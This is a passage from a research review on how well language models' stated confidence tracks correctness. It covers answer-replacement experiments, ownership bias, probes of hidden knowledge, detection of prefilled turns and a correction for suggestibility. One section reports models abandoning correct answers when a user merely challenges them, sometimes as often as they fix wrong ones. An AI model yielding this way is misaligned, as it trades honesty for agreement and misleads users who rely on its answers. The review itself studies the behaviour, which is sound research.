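For GPT-4o and Gemini, a subject's fame predicted confidence better than knowing the fact did. Among obscure subjects, where fame no longer made a difference, knowing the fact still correlated with confidence at 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. This small effect of real knowledge resembles the small contrast in the answer-swapping tests, but it comes from observing the models' ratings, not from changing their answers.

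The October 2026 study of six models, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, shows how badly stated confidence can fail in recent systems on an unusual task. The models had to match three short texts to the age and gender of their authors, with guessing giving 33% accuracy. When the texts came with no description of their source, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence |
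|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

The least accurate model was the most confident, and the most accurate was among the least confident. Within five of the six models, confidence was either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with correctness. The study used only three texts, chosen because the youngest author wrote like an adult, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary questions. It also didn't swap any answers, so it can't show whether doing so would have changed the models' ratings.

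*Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to truth injection. It tested ten hosted models with questions about computer-generated images, for which the correct answers are known exactly. It then replayed each conversation, with the model's original answer in place, and added a challenge from the user. Some challenges only expressed doubt. Others named another answer, which was correct if the model had been wrong and wrong if the model had been right.

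This is the hint form of truth injection, with the reverse test included. The main outcome was whether the model changed its answer. These are the rates for the simplest questions, which ask about something directly visible in the image:

| Model | Gave up a correct answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 2% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20% | 59% |
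| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71% | 72% |

When challenged, Claude Sonnet 5 changed right answers about as often as wrong ones, while the other four models in the table were much more likely to change wrong answers. Part of that difference may arise because models tend to give wrong answers to harder questions, where they have less reason to keep their answers. The rates also include changes that the models would have made without any challenge.

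In this test, Jawaid and colleagues asked for a confidence rating only after the challenge, so there is no earlier rating of the original answer to compare it with. The rating is also for whichever answer the model then gives. A model that switches from "architect" to "politician" rates an answer it has just chosen, while one that keeps "architect" rates an answer that someone has just disputed. Neither case shows how confident the model would be in "politician" if it were already committed to that answer.

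Qwen3.5-9B, one of Kim and Kang's five models, is from 2026 and underwent a true replacement test, but it is small and ran with its thinking mode off. Researchers can run the same test on hosted frontier models, but the effect may be hard to detect. When Xia and colleagues changed only the wording or scale of the confidence request, the ratings had an average standard deviation of about nine points out of 100. A contrast of five or six points, like the one in the small open models, would be easy to mistake for an effect of wording unless the correct and wrong answers came with identical prompts.

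## Can the model tell that the injected answer is true?

A model's confidence can't depend on whether "politician" is correct if the model never learned anything about Henry Feilden. A correctness contrast of zero can therefore mean either that the model hadn't learned the right answers or that it had learned them but its confidence didn't depend on them. Zhao and colleagues don't describe checking whether the model had learned the right answers, so their results fit either explanation.

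### What a rational reporter would do

A "rational reporter" is a hypothetical model that always states the probability, given its own information, that the answer it is rating is correct. How much its confidence should change depends on why it got the question wrong. The percentages below are invented and assume that Feilden had only one occupation.

| Why the model said "architect" | "Architect" | "Politician" (gold) | "Priest" (wrong) | Change with gold | Correctness contrast |
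|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It knows the gold answer but said something else | 5 | 90 | 1 | +85 | +89 |
| It has a confident false belief | 90 | 4 | 2 | −86 | +2 |
| It has no relevant knowledge | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

A model can show a large contrast only if it has learned the gold answer. If it has learned a false answer instead, its confidence falls steeply for any replacement, true or false.

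A real set of errors will be a mixture. If the model had learned the correct answer to 10 of 100 questions, a wrong answer to 40 and nothing about the other 50, inserting the truth would lower its average confidence by 25.9 points. The average contrast would be only +9.7, even though the model's stated confidence would perfectly reflect what it had learned.

The false-belief row closely resembles the sharp-fall group in the truth injection study, where "priest" lowered confidence almost as much as "politician". That similarity alone is therefore not evidence of a fault in how the model reports confidence.

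Even if a model doesn't know which of two competing answers is correct, it shouldn't be highly confident in both, as in the earlier example of Sydney and Canberra. But if Qwen2.5-3B started at its average TSLD of 10.05 and fell by 8.50, it would end at 1.55 and still prefer high numbers for "politician".

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Models make mistakes about facts they know. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, asked three open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) each question six times. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were. They then changed the prompt and asked about the known facts again.

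The models now got between 4% and 24% of the known facts wrong. The error rates were highest when the prompt contained examples of wrong answers, but even when the prompt asked for factual answers, the models got 4% to 12% wrong. With that prompt, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

A further instruction, to be factual whatever problems the text contained, corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts, depending on the model and prompt, but at most 3.2% of the errors on unknown facts. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, though the study left out facts that a model gets right only some of the time.

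Models can also have information about correctness that doesn't show in their answers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answers were right. On TriviaQA, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.74 for the better of two versions of P(True).

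Much of that score could come from question difficulty, since a probe applied to the activations at the end of the question, before any answer, already reached 0.76. In a second test, which kept the question constant, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model had shown no preference for the correct answer.

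These probes worked poorly on other kinds of tasks, where they rarely did better than a simple score based on the model's output logits, so they may detect something specific to factual recall rather than truth in general.

### Correct answers that the model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge of exactly the kind that truth injection needs. They measured how well a model ranks correct answers above wrong ones to the same question:

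K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer

A question's difficulty can't raise K, because both answers in a pair belong to the same question. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the gold answer if it wasn't among them. They compared K for a probe with K for the probability of the answer's tokens and for P(True). The probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best of these, with gains ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

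On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the gold answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Truth injection could in principle reveal this knowledge, because it supplies the answer the model fails to generate, but the model's stated confidence may not reflect it. Gekhman and colleagues also asked for confidence scores in early tests, but used P(True) instead because the scores performed so poorly.

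One of their examples shows how much the result can depend on the measure. Gemma-2-9B had to name the company that makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and "BMW" was by far the model's most likely answer. These are the scores for five of the six candidate answers:

| Answer | Correct? | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
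| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses (gold) | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

Replacing the model's wrong answer, "BMW", with the correct one, "Volvo Buses", lowers the answer probability by 0.76 but raises P(True) by 0.04 and the probe's score by 0.44. The correctness contrast depends heavily on which wrong answer is used for comparison. For P(True), the contrast is zero against "BMW Group" but 0.98 against "Stellantis". "BMW Group" is a poor choice because it is another name for the model's original wrong answer.

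A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it when stating its confidence. The evidence about Qwen2.5-3B, the model in the answer-substitution control, is also less direct. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) predicted whether the model's TriviaQA answers were right with 74.9% accuracy from its activations and 65.2% from its stated confidence. Always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 56.5%. They read the activations at the first token of the answer, so the higher accuracy from activations could partly reflect how difficult the question was.

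Larger models have probably stored more of the answers they get wrong. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they couldn't reliably recall 25% to 33% when asked directly. The standard for reliable recall was strict, because the model had to do well on four differently worded questions, two of which asked for the fact in reverse.

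Ignorance is therefore a less plausible explanation for a contrast of zero in a frontier model than in a model with 3 billion parameters, at least for facts found on Wikipedia. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. It could also change the result of truth injection, because a model might recall the answer while thinking, before it states its confidence.

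### Having the facts but still believing the answer

A model can have the facts that refute its answer without using them to judge that answer. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied this in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For example, one wrong answer to their question asking for a politician born in New York City is Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. In a separate conversation, they asked the model for facts about the person it had named, such as her birthplace. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted it.

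They then put the wrong answer in the model's turn and let the model continue, to see whether it would retract the answer. The models retracted at most about a quarter of these answers, and in one case only 1.5%.

Yang and Jia used probes trained on other questions to estimate the model's belief, meaning whether it internally treated an answer as correct. Answers the model kept had similarly high belief scores whether they were right or wrong. Answers it retracted had low scores, even when they were correct. Retraction was therefore more closely related to the model's belief than to the answer's correctness.

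To test whether belief caused this behaviour, they changed the models' beliefs directly. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations for correct and incorrect answers, then added or subtracted that difference at the last token of the answer. Pushing towards disbelief made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, while pushing towards belief brought retractions close to zero.

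In Llama-3.1-8B, the push towards disbelief raised the share of wrong answers retracted from 26% to 93% on questions like the one about New York. But the share of its retractions that were justified fell from 90% to 52%. About half of the answers in the test were wrong, so the model was retracting right and wrong answers at almost the same rate.

Retracting an answer is different from stating low confidence in it, so this doesn't show that the same push would change a confidence rating. It does complicate the table of three cases, because a model can pass a separate test of its knowledge and still treat its wrong answer as true when that answer is in its context. If its confidence then falls when "politician" replaces "architect", the model may be failing to apply its knowledge rather than misreporting its confidence.

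### Confidence as a measure of how settled the answer is

A model could be trained to report its accuracy, but that doesn't guarantee it will learn to detect the truth. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. They compared the predictions with two quantities. Accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Consistency was how concentrated its probabilities were, whichever option they favoured:

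consistency = 1 − H ÷ ln(M)

M is the number of options and H is the entropy of their probabilities, −Σ p ln(p). Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives one of four options 94% and the others 2% each. Its consistency is 0.79 whether the favoured option is right or wrong, but its accuracy is 0.94 if it is right and 0.02 if it is wrong.

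Before training, the model's stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the researchers had also switched from asking the model for its confidence to reading it from a probe.

On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency (by 0.27). On science and medicine, where the test covered new topics, it correlated more strongly with consistency (by 0.12). Confidence was therefore high on many questions where a model firmly preferred a wrong option. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be impossible to detect from inside the model.

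The hidden-knowledge results are more encouraging, but they are compatible with those of Yax and colleagues, who measured confidence before any answer appeared. Gekhman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to evaluate, and a model may be able to recognise a correct answer even when it can't predict its own errors.

Yax and colleagues didn't replace any answers, so extending their result to an injected answer takes some guesswork. If stated confidence depended only on how concentrated the model's probability was on a few possible answers, inserting "politician" wouldn't change it, since the question is the same. But if it depended on the rated answer's share of that probability, confidence would fall sharply for any answer the model would seldom give, whether or not the answer was true.

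Zhao and colleagues found large falls in confidence, which fit the second possibility better. An experimenter could test this possibility by sampling 30 answers to each question. If it is correct, confidence should fall much further when 28 of the 30 answers are "architect" than when the model gives a dozen different occupations.

### Answers that are merely familiar or likely

Familiarity can also produce a contrast. If a dataset contains far more politicians than priests, a rational reporter that has never heard of Feilden might give "politician" 20% and "priest" 3%. The resulting contrast of +17 would reflect how common the occupations are.

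Using each answer once as the truth and once as the error removes this effect. Let T be the confidence gained from being correct, and F the confidence an answer gets from familiarity. For Feilden, who was a politician, and for another person who was a priest, the contrasts are:

Feilden: T + F(politician) − F(priest)

The priest: T + F(priest) − F(politician)

Their average is T, provided that truth and familiarity simply add together.

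Token probability is harder to separate from truth. A model that knows Feilden was a politician will usually give "politician" a higher probability, so choosing a wrong answer with the same probability could remove part of the effect the test is meant to measure. If the probabilities are not matched, the model's confidence might depend on how likely the wording is rather than on whether the answer is true. Reporting the contrast both with and without matching is safer.

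Fluency, or how natural an answer sounds, can also differ between two correct answers. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" almost six times the score of "Volvo", although both were correct. Kim and Kang found that stated confidence also changed when they supplied a different correct wording.

In models that reason before rating an answer, the wording of the reasoning might also affect the rating. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, searched the reasoning of seven models for phrases that predicted confidence, which they mostly measured as the probability of the chosen option. Phrases containing "option", "maybe" or "perhaps" often went with higher confidence, while phrases about checking the work often went with lower confidence.

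Their evidence that these phrases cause overconfidence is mixed. Telling the models to avoid the phrases associated with high confidence lowered ECE in six of the seven models, but telling them to use those phrases also lowered it in five. The instructions also changed accuracy, which affects ECE. The study gives a reason to check the reasoning text, but it can't explain the results of truth injection because it didn't vary the familiarity of the answer itself.

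### How to sort questions by knowledge

Before injecting an answer, experimenters can test whether the model can identify the correct one. They should do this in separate conversations so that the gold answer doesn't leak into the main test. They also shouldn't use stated confidence for this check, because that is the measure the main test evaluates.

| Check | Evidence that the model knows the answer | Main weakness |
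|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | It often produces the gold answer | Misses answers that it can recognise but not produce |
| Multiple choice | It picks the gold answer when the options are shuffled | It may pick the most familiar option |
| Questions about its own answer | Its replies contradict that answer | Shows that the answer is wrong, not which one is right |
| Internal probe | The gold answer scores above all the wrong ones | Needs access to activations, and the probe may not transfer |

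If a model produces the gold answer 5% of the time, six independent samples will miss it 74% of the time (0.95⁶), and 30 samples will miss it 21% of the time. A thousand samples will almost certainly include such an answer, but Gekhman and colleagues showed that even a thousand can miss an answer that the model's activations rank first.

Sampling also helps to identify false beliefs. Orgad and colleagues classed a question as consistently incorrect if at least half of the 30 answers were the same wrong one, which corresponds roughly to a false belief. They put questions with more than ten different answers in another group, which corresponds roughly to a lack of knowledge. Questions with a few correct answers among many wrong ones are harder to classify, since the model may have partial knowledge or may be guessing.

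For multiple choice, Calderon and colleagues asked each question eight times and put the correct option in each of the four positions twice. A model that always picks the first option would get only two right. If the pass mark is five out of eight, a model that guesses at random passes 2.7% of the time. But a model that always guesses "politician" because it is the most common occupation would get all eight right for Feilden, so the wrong options need to be about as familiar as the correct one.

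After sorting the questions, the experimenter can report the correctness contrast for each group. A contrast near zero isn't a fault on questions where the model has no relevant knowledge. On questions where the model passes both the sampling and multiple-choice checks, the same result is much stronger evidence that its stated confidence doesn't depend on what it knows.

### When the gold answer is wrong or incomplete

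All of this assumes that the gold answer is true and the other answers are false. Datasets sometimes contain errors or list only one of several correct answers. If the gold answer and the matched wrong answer are both false, or both true, the real contrast for that pair is zero, which pulls the average towards zero. If the labels are swapped, a truth-sensitive model will produce a negative contrast for that pair.

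These errors might seem too rare to matter, but truth injection concentrates them. Suppose 3% of the gold answers in a set of 1,000 questions are false, and a model gets 80% of the questions right in reality, regardless of which labels are false. Assume too that it never happens to give one of the false gold answers. The dataset will then mark these answers as wrong:

- 194 real mistakes on the 970 questions with true gold answers
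- all 30 answers to the questions with false gold answers, 24 of which are actually correct

Questions with false gold answers now make up 30 of the 224 in the test, or 13%. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the share is 38%, because such a model makes fewer real mistakes while the number of false gold answers stays the same. On most of these questions, "truth injection" replaces a correct answer with a false one, which should lower the model's confidence. A very accurate model could therefore appear to lose confidence when given true answers.

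Selecting confident answers that were marked wrong could make this worse, since the model may be confident because the answer is correct. Experimenters should therefore check these answers by hand first.

Researchers can also avoid questions that may have several correct answers, such as those about occupations. Calderon and colleagues discarded a fact if any of its questions failed an automatic check for ambiguity, which cut about 5,000 candidates to about 2,200. A manual check then removed fewer than 2% of those. Gekhman and colleagues chose facts that were hard to guess and had a single answer, such as the maker of a product, but warn that one wrong label can still change whether a model seems to know a fact perfectly. With 1,000 sampled answers to a question, marking a single correct answer as wrong could make the model's knowledge seem imperfect.

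## Does it matter where the answer appears and who seems to have given it?

In the replacement form of truth injection, the model rates an answer that looks like its own. In the hint form, the correct answer comes from a user or a document. If the position of an answer affects stated confidence, the two forms can give different results for the same question. A single experiment can also mislead if it changes both the answer and its position.

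### The same answer in two positions

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the effect of position using four-option MMLU questions. They put each option in turn into either the model's own message or the user's, and asked the model how confident it was in that option. They asked in three ways: P(True), a percentage, and seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers from 0 to 1. They tested six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, a smaller and a larger version each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

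Every model was more confident when the answer was in its own message, whichever way the researchers asked. They call this *ownership bias*. It also appeared on other tasks and in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The figures show how much higher confidence was for the model's own message, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Models and task | P(True) | Percentage | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, MMLU | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.268 |
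| Six open models, MMLU without the options | 0.075 | 0.165 | 0.196 |
| Six open models, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.195 | 0.101 | 0.135 |
| Six open models, TruthfulQA | 0.094 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.222 |

The bias varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. When the models stated their confidence as percentages on MMLU, the bias was only 0.015 in the larger Llama model but 0.354 in the larger Qwen model.

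"Ownership" is a slightly misleading name, because the researchers inserted all four options and a model would have chosen only one of them. The bias therefore comes from where the answer appears, regardless of who wrote it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it must have been confident in it.

The two prompts also differ in wording. The question is about "your answer" when the answer is in the model's message, and about "the answer" when it is in the user's message. In the second case, the user also introduces the problem as one that comes with an answer. The word "your" may cause some of the difference in results, and using "the answer" in both prompts would show how much.

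In the replacement form, "architect" and "politician" both appear in the model's message, so a constant boost doesn't affect the change in confidence. If an experimenter instead leaves "architect" in the model's message and puts "politician" in the user's, only "architect" gets the boost. With the average bias of 18 points, confidence could then fall from 90 to 72 even if the model would otherwise rate the two answers equally. Even when both answers are in the model's message, the boost can push both ratings towards the top of the scale, where a real difference between them is harder to see.

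Even when the model chose the answer itself, it is more confident in that answer when it can see it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city. The model was then asked for a final answer, with its first choice either visible or replaced by "xx". Its confidence in the first choice was 0.21 higher when that choice was visible. The experiment measured confidence as the calibrated probability of the answer's letter, so the result may not apply exactly to confidence that the model writes as a number.

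### A remedy that lowers confidence

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a simple remedy for overconfidence: move the model's answer into a user message before asking for a rating. They compared the results with those of base models, which have not yet had the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and chat. These are the average calibration errors (ECE) across all four options on MMLU:

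| Model and position of the answer | P(True) | Percentage | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Instruction-tuned, in its own message | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Instruction-tuned, in the user's message | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

In normal use, the base models were better calibrated than the instruction-tuned models. Moving the answer closed about half of that gap for P(True) and most of it for percentages. With phrases, the instruction-tuned models ended up better calibrated than the base models.

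However, a model could achieve this without getting better at recognizing correct answers. Exactly one option in four is correct, so a model that gave every option 25% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. Any change that lowers very high ratings therefore improves calibration here. After the move, the average Brier scores were 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases, so only the phrases did better than a constant 25%.

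The two Qwen3 models are an exception. Their Brier scores with phrases were about 0.06 after the move, which is possible only if they gave right options much more confidence than wrong ones. This suggests that truth injection should compare right and wrong answers in both positions, since a model's ratings may depend on correctness in one position but not the other.

### Can a model tell that someone has overwritten its turn?

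A model might state less confidence in the injected answer because it detects that the answer isn't its own. People often fail to notice when an experimenter has swapped their choice for another, a failure psychologists call *choice blindness*.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested both people and language models. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and chose the better one. On some trials, the next page presented the rejected response as their choice, and they had to justify it. They detected only 9% of the 200 swaps.

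Wu then had 15 language models choose between two responses and calmly told each one that it had preferred the other. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. But each model's original choice was still in the conversation, so the model could refer to it. When the first message gave the choice without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models. In DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

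Truth injection removes the original answer, so the model can't compare the injected answer with it. The model can detect only that the injected answer isn't one it would normally give.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, created this situation with questions about preferences, such as whether indie games are better than blockbusters. They used only questions that a model answered the same way across seven different wordings. In the version closest to truth injection, they wrote a whole earlier message as if from the model, favouring the option it normally rejected, and then asked for its final answer. Afterwards they asked the model whether someone else had written any of its earlier messages.

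Claude Opus 4.5 identified about 9% of these invented messages, and it never reported tampering in an untampered conversation. In another 28% of cases, it moved away from the inserted preference but still accepted the message as its own. It detected the insertion more often, in 35% of cases, when the researchers inserted reasoning instead of a completed message.

The style of the inserted text mainly affected whether a model identified it as foreign, while disagreement with the model's preference mainly affected whether the model returned to its usual answer. A single word such as "politician" has hardly any style, so a model may seldom identify it as foreign but still return to its usual answer. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues deliberately left out questions with factual answers.

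Kumaran and colleagues did overwrite factual answers, in a very easy task. They asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, which it always got right, and then replaced its answer with the wrong one. When they asked again, Gemma changed the inserted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its own correct answer was left in place. So the model usually changes a wrong answer placed in its turn when the mistake is easy to spot, though an obscure person's occupation is much harder to check than whether a number is even.

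Models seldom mention tampering unless someone asks. In a further experiment with 14 models, Wang and colleagues replaced earlier messages and simply asked the models to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever commented on the replacement.

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, also found that models rarely say their text was changed, even when the edits are much stranger. As 19 open models answered easy questions, Cetoli replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word, such as "canoe". Depending on the model, it remarked that a word was out of place in between 1% and 46% of its replies, but fewer than 0.1% of replies included a statement that a word had been substituted. Most of the explanations the models gave were innocent, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question.

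The edits still affected all 19 models, as the words after a substitution were less predictable on average than those in an unedited answer. A model that doesn't mention an edit may therefore have reacted to it in other ways, including in its confidence. But we should expect a weaker reaction to "politician" than to "canoe", because it is a far more natural edit.

### What detection would do to the measurement

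Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compared how certain a model was about its next token while processing its own responses and other models' responses to the same questions. The model's next-token probabilities were more spread out after another model's text.

Unfamiliar text could lower TSLD, the measure Zhao and colleagues used, for reasons unrelated to truth. If it multiplied all the model's logits by 0.8, the most likely confidence number would stay the same, but a TSLD of 10.05 would fall to 8.04. "Politician" and "priest" would both cause this fall, and a reader could easily mistake it for a loss of confidence in the answer.

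The effect probably explains little of the fall in the truth injection study. It was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size, and Zhao and colleagues used models with about 3 billion. The foreign texts were also full responses rather than single words. The effect could matter more in a much larger model.

Detection could also remove the ownership boost. If a model stops treating "politician" as its own answer, its confidence may drop by as much as it would if the answer appeared in the user's message instead. This doesn't affect the correctness contrast if it happens equally often for true and false replacements.

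A model may disown false answers more often than true ones, which would widen the gap in confidence between them. Suppose that disowning an answer lowers the model's stated confidence by 20 points, and that the model disowns 10% of true replacements and 30% of false ones. Confidence then falls by an average of 2 points for true answers and 6 for false ones, which adds 4 points to the gap. That is most of the 5.6-point advantage Kim and Kang found for correct answers. These extra points depend on whether the answer is true, but they could disappear if the same answers appeared in a user's message.

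A model that doesn't accept the replacement may rate a different answer instead. For example, it might state 90% confidence that Feilden was an architect, which the experimenter would record as 90% for "politician". Naming the answer in the confidence question ("How likely is it that 'politician' is correct?") makes this mistake less likely, as long as every condition uses the same wording.

Experimenters can test whether the model notices an inserted answer by asking it who wrote the answer, in a separate copy of the conversation, after taking the confidence reading. Warning the model beforehand is a bad idea, because Wang and colleagues found that warnings increased false alarms as well as detection. Their software had also added hidden formatting tags to some messages, which Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned as a clue, so it is worth checking that the raw requests differ only in the answer.

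In Kim and Kang's control, re-supplying a model's own answer left nearly all ratings unchanged, which suggests that inserting an answer has little effect on the ratings by itself. The control doesn't test how a model reacts to an answer it would not have given.

### Hints that are true, false or irrelevant

The hint form avoids presenting the answer as the model's own, but it introduces a source that the model may or may not treat as reliable. In an early version of this test, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict whether it could answer a question. Its estimate rose when the prompt included relevant source material or hints towards solving a mathematics problem. This is sensible, since both make a correct answer more likely, but the estimate was about the model's ability to answer, not about any particular answer.

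Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested a wider range of hints with two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. They gave the models science questions from SciQ, trivia questions and GSM8K mathematics problems, with different kinds of evidence. Gold evidence was the supporting text from the dataset. Conflicting evidence replaced its sentences with ones that contradicted them, and irrelevant evidence came from another question. The table shows mean stated confidence, with accuracy in brackets:

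| Model and dataset | No evidence | Gold | Conflicting | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, SciQ | 0.851 (0.670) | 0.943 (0.841) | 0.827 (0.572) | 0.714 (0.530) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, GSM8K | 0.740 (0.078) | 0.998 (0.951) | 0.931 (0.023) | 0.765 (0.066) |
| GPT-4o, SciQ | 0.925 (0.730) | 0.986 (0.915) | 0.875 (0.675) | 0.861 (0.700) |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 0.924 (0.240) | 0.991 (0.970) | 0.883 (0.165) | 0.890 (0.195) |

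Gold evidence raised confidence every time, but perhaps not because it was true. The second row shows that GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence on mathematics problems also rose with false evidence, from 0.740 to 0.931, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. Without the conflicting condition, a researcher could easily have concluded that the model had recognized the truth.

GPT-4o's confidence changed more sensibly, falling on all three datasets when the evidence was false. But irrelevant evidence also lowered it, when it should have had no effect. Some of the drop may therefore come from distraction rather than from recognizing that the evidence was false.

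The models seemed to rely more on true evidence than on contradictory evidence when they were given both. When Kim and colleagues added half as many contradictory sentences as there were true ones in the gold evidence, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell from 91.5% to 90.5%, and its confidence fell from 0.986 to 0.977. Adding as many contradictory sentences as true ones made little further difference. Performance dropped sharply only when no gold sentences were left.

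Kim and colleagues describe this as a bias towards gold evidence, and suggest that the models favour text that agrees with what they have already learned. The bias is some of the best evidence for truth-sensitivity in the hint form. But familiarity could also produce it, because the gold text comes from public datasets that the models may have seen in training, while the false sentences were new.

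These results also can't replace truth injection, because the models rated whatever answer they gave after reading the evidence, as they did after the challenges in *Geometric Parrots*. To measure how a hint affects confidence in an answer, the experimenter has to ask about the same answer with and without the hint.

### Suggestibility

A model's stated confidence in a claim can rise just because the claim is in the prompt, even if no source supports it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this *suggestibility*. They argue that a model with little information about a topic may treat a claim's presence in the prompt as evidence for it.

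In the example from Wang and Stengel-Eskin's conference slides, a model gives 90% confidence to the claim that Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980. Asked separately, it also gives 90% to the claim that he was born in 1990. The two claims can't both be true, so the confidences should add up to no more than 100%, but they add up to 180%.

They tested the idea with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model proposed ten answers to each question and rated each one in a separate prompt, using P(True). If the model were suggestible on topics it knew little about, its total confidence across the ten answers should be higher for questions it had answered wrongly, whereas if it recognised its own ignorance, the total should be lower. The mean and median totals were both higher for those questions, as suggestibility predicts.

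This supports the idea that mentioning a claim raises a model's confidence in it, but doesn't prove it. A model can't rate a claim without seeing it, so there is no earlier rating to compare with. A general habit of saying "yes" when unsure would produce the same totals, so the data from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues fit either explanation. Their models' total confidence across four options averaged about 135% to 243%, depending on the method, when the options appeared in the user's message. It rose to between 198% and 315% when they appeared in the model's own message, so ownership bias seems to add to whatever else inflates the ratings.

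### Correcting for suggestibility with false alternatives

Wang and Stengel-Eskin's correction divides the confidence in an answer by the total confidence in that answer and its rivals. The model writes the rivals itself, which they call distractors. With c₀ for the confidence in the main answer and cᵢ for the confidence in each distractor:

β = max(1, c₀ + Σ cᵢ × uᵢ × kᵢ)

normalized confidence = c₀ ÷ β

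The weight uᵢ is smaller for distractors that repeat each other, and kᵢ is close to zero for distractors that don't contradict the main answer. A small separate model estimates both weights from how strongly the answers imply or contradict one another. The limit of 1 prevents the correction from raising confidence when the distractors are all implausible. In the Kang example, β is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so the corrected confidence in each year is 0.9 ÷ 1.8 = 50%.

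The weights matter more in the earlier example about the Volvo B58 bus, where Gemma-2-9B gave high P(True) scores to both the right company and the wrong one. This is the calculation for the gold answer, "Volvo Buses", using five of the candidate answers and treating "BMW" and "BMW Group" as exact duplicates:

| Answer | P(True) | Combined weight | Contribution to β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (main answer) | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 |
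| Volvo | 0.926 | 0, because it doesn't contradict the main answer | 0 |
| BMW | 0.941 | ½ | 0.471 |
| BMW Group | 0.980 | ½ | 0.490 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 1 | about 0 |

β is 1.94, so the normalized confidence in "Volvo Buses" is 0.980 ÷ 1.94, or about 0.51. The same calculation for "BMW" gives 0.941 ÷ 1.89, or about 0.50. The raw scores looked like near-certainty in two incompatible answers, while the normalized ones correctly show that the model can't decide between them.

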